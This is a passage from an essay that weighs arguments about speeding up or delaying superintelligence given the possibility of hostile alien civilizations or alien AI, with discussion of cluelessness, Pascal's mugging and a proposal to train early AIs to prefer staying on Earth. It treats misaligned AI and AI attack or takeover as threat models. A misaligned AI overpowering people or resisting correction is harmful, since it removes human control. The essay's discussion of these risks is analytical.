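Naudé draws the opposite lesson from the possibility of dangerous aliens. He argues that an alien AI may attack humans out of fear or to take their resources, and that humans will need their own AI to detect it and defend themselves. He therefore recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution, and keeping the economy growing until humans can afford to expand into the Galaxy. He thinks an alien AI may eventually wipe out humanity if humans lack advanced AI, and that having it would give them at least a small chance of survival.

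Naudé uses simple games to argue that the danger is real. In one of them, an alien civilization that has heard from Earth can strike or do nothing. Striking benefits the aliens and destroys Earth, while doing nothing leaves Earth free to destroy them later, so they strike. But the game assumes that a strike always works, that no one else sees it, and that aliens gain nothing from leaving Earth alone. Korhonen's model of an attack gives reasons to doubt the first two assumptions, and Lane's idea that aliens would want information contradicts the third.

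Even if the danger is real, it supports building a superintelligence eventually, not necessarily quickly. Naudé cites an estimate that humans might meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If the danger were spread evenly over that time, a 50-year delay would add a one in 10 million chance of being caught unprepared. If the same delay raised the chance of alignment by one percentage point, it would be worth 0.0094 in the earlier model, which is 94,000 times the added risk.

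The argument isn't much stronger if the aliens are close. A civilization millions of years ahead could strike at any time, and getting a superintelligence 20 years sooner would matter only if the aliens struck within those 20 years. By Lane's reasoning, they would be most likely to strike just as humans were about to succeed, so hurrying would make the attack come sooner. Naudé also advises humanity to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which would be hard to do while racing to settle the Galaxy.

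Soares agrees with Naudé that humans can't do without superintelligence forever. He guesses that if they never built it, there would be an 80 per cent chance that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower them. He still wants to delay it until people know how to align it, because a misaligned AI on Earth is a danger now and he expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away.

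### Acting when the probabilities may cancel

For many choices that might affect how aliens treat Earth, it is hard to say whether the effect would be good or bad. Slowing AI development might please watchers who value caution and annoy a host that wants another superintelligence. Broadcasting a warning might win goodwill or help a hostile power decide when to strike.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness, which can look alike. If you take a different bus today, you slightly change who meets whom and so who is born for centuries to come. One of those people may become a tyrant, but taking your usual bus is just as likely to produce one. Greaves thinks this simple cluelessness is harmless, because you have no reason to favour either possibility, so you can treat them as equally likely and choose the bus by its timetable. Complex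 cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, so you can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Most questions about provoking aliens are complex in Greaves's sense. For example, there are specific reasons to think a broadcast would help and others to think it would hurt, and the two sets of reasons are not symmetric. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests a more basic problem, which is that the concepts people use to think about very different minds, including rationality, may be too human to apply to them.

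Very large stakes make this worse. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the story is almost certainly false. But he believes that twice as much happiness is always twice as good, so however small a probability he gives the story, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. An appeal to trillions of alien worlds can work in the same way. A one in a trillion chance of saving a trillion worlds saves one world in expectation, which is more than almost anything else a person could achieve.

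One reply is that there is always an opposite story. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that whatever makes the mugger's tale more believable also makes it more believable that the mugger is an evil tempter who will punish Pascal for paying. Yudkowsky warns in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that the stories have to cancel exactly for this reply to work. If a broadcast has a 1.0 in a trillion chance of saving a trillion worlds and a 1.1 in a trillion chance of dooming them, the difference is still worth a tenth of a world, and it counts against broadcasting. Changing the second number to 0.9 would make it count in favour. Nobody can estimate such probabilities anywhere near that precisely.

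Ignoring tiny probabilities has its own problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it would give up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. They show that recklessness conflicts with some very plausible principles and leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. But the alternative, which they call timidity, can mean turning down an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk.

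Someone who believed the 2.5 per cent chance in the worked model should treat it like any other modest risk, because it is not tiny in this sense. It would change the value of alignment only slightly. A plan that depends on one-in-a-trillion chances is different, because a small change in a guess can reverse the case for it. Such chances are a poor reason to do something that requires large sacrifices or can't be undone, such as racing to build AI or setting up a permanent world government to keep people at home.

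It makes more sense to choose actions that are worthwhile for ordinary reasons and remain so under most assumptions about aliens. Alignment work is one example, since in the model it is worth at least 0.9 whether or not anyone is watching. Searching for other civilizations is another, because it could show which of the opposing assumptions is true. Bostrom suggests keeping resources available, and staying willing to use them morally, until humans can learn what the host wants or come closer to matching its knowledge.

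Riché proposes training early AIs to prefer not to colonize space. A misaligned AI with this preference might stay on Earth, which would spare other worlds and give watchers less reason to attack. The training might fail for the same reasons alignment did, although getting an AI to stay on Earth could be easier than giving it good values. If the AI turned out well and still accepted correction, people could remove the preference later, but they could not recall a probe already traveling at half the speed of light.
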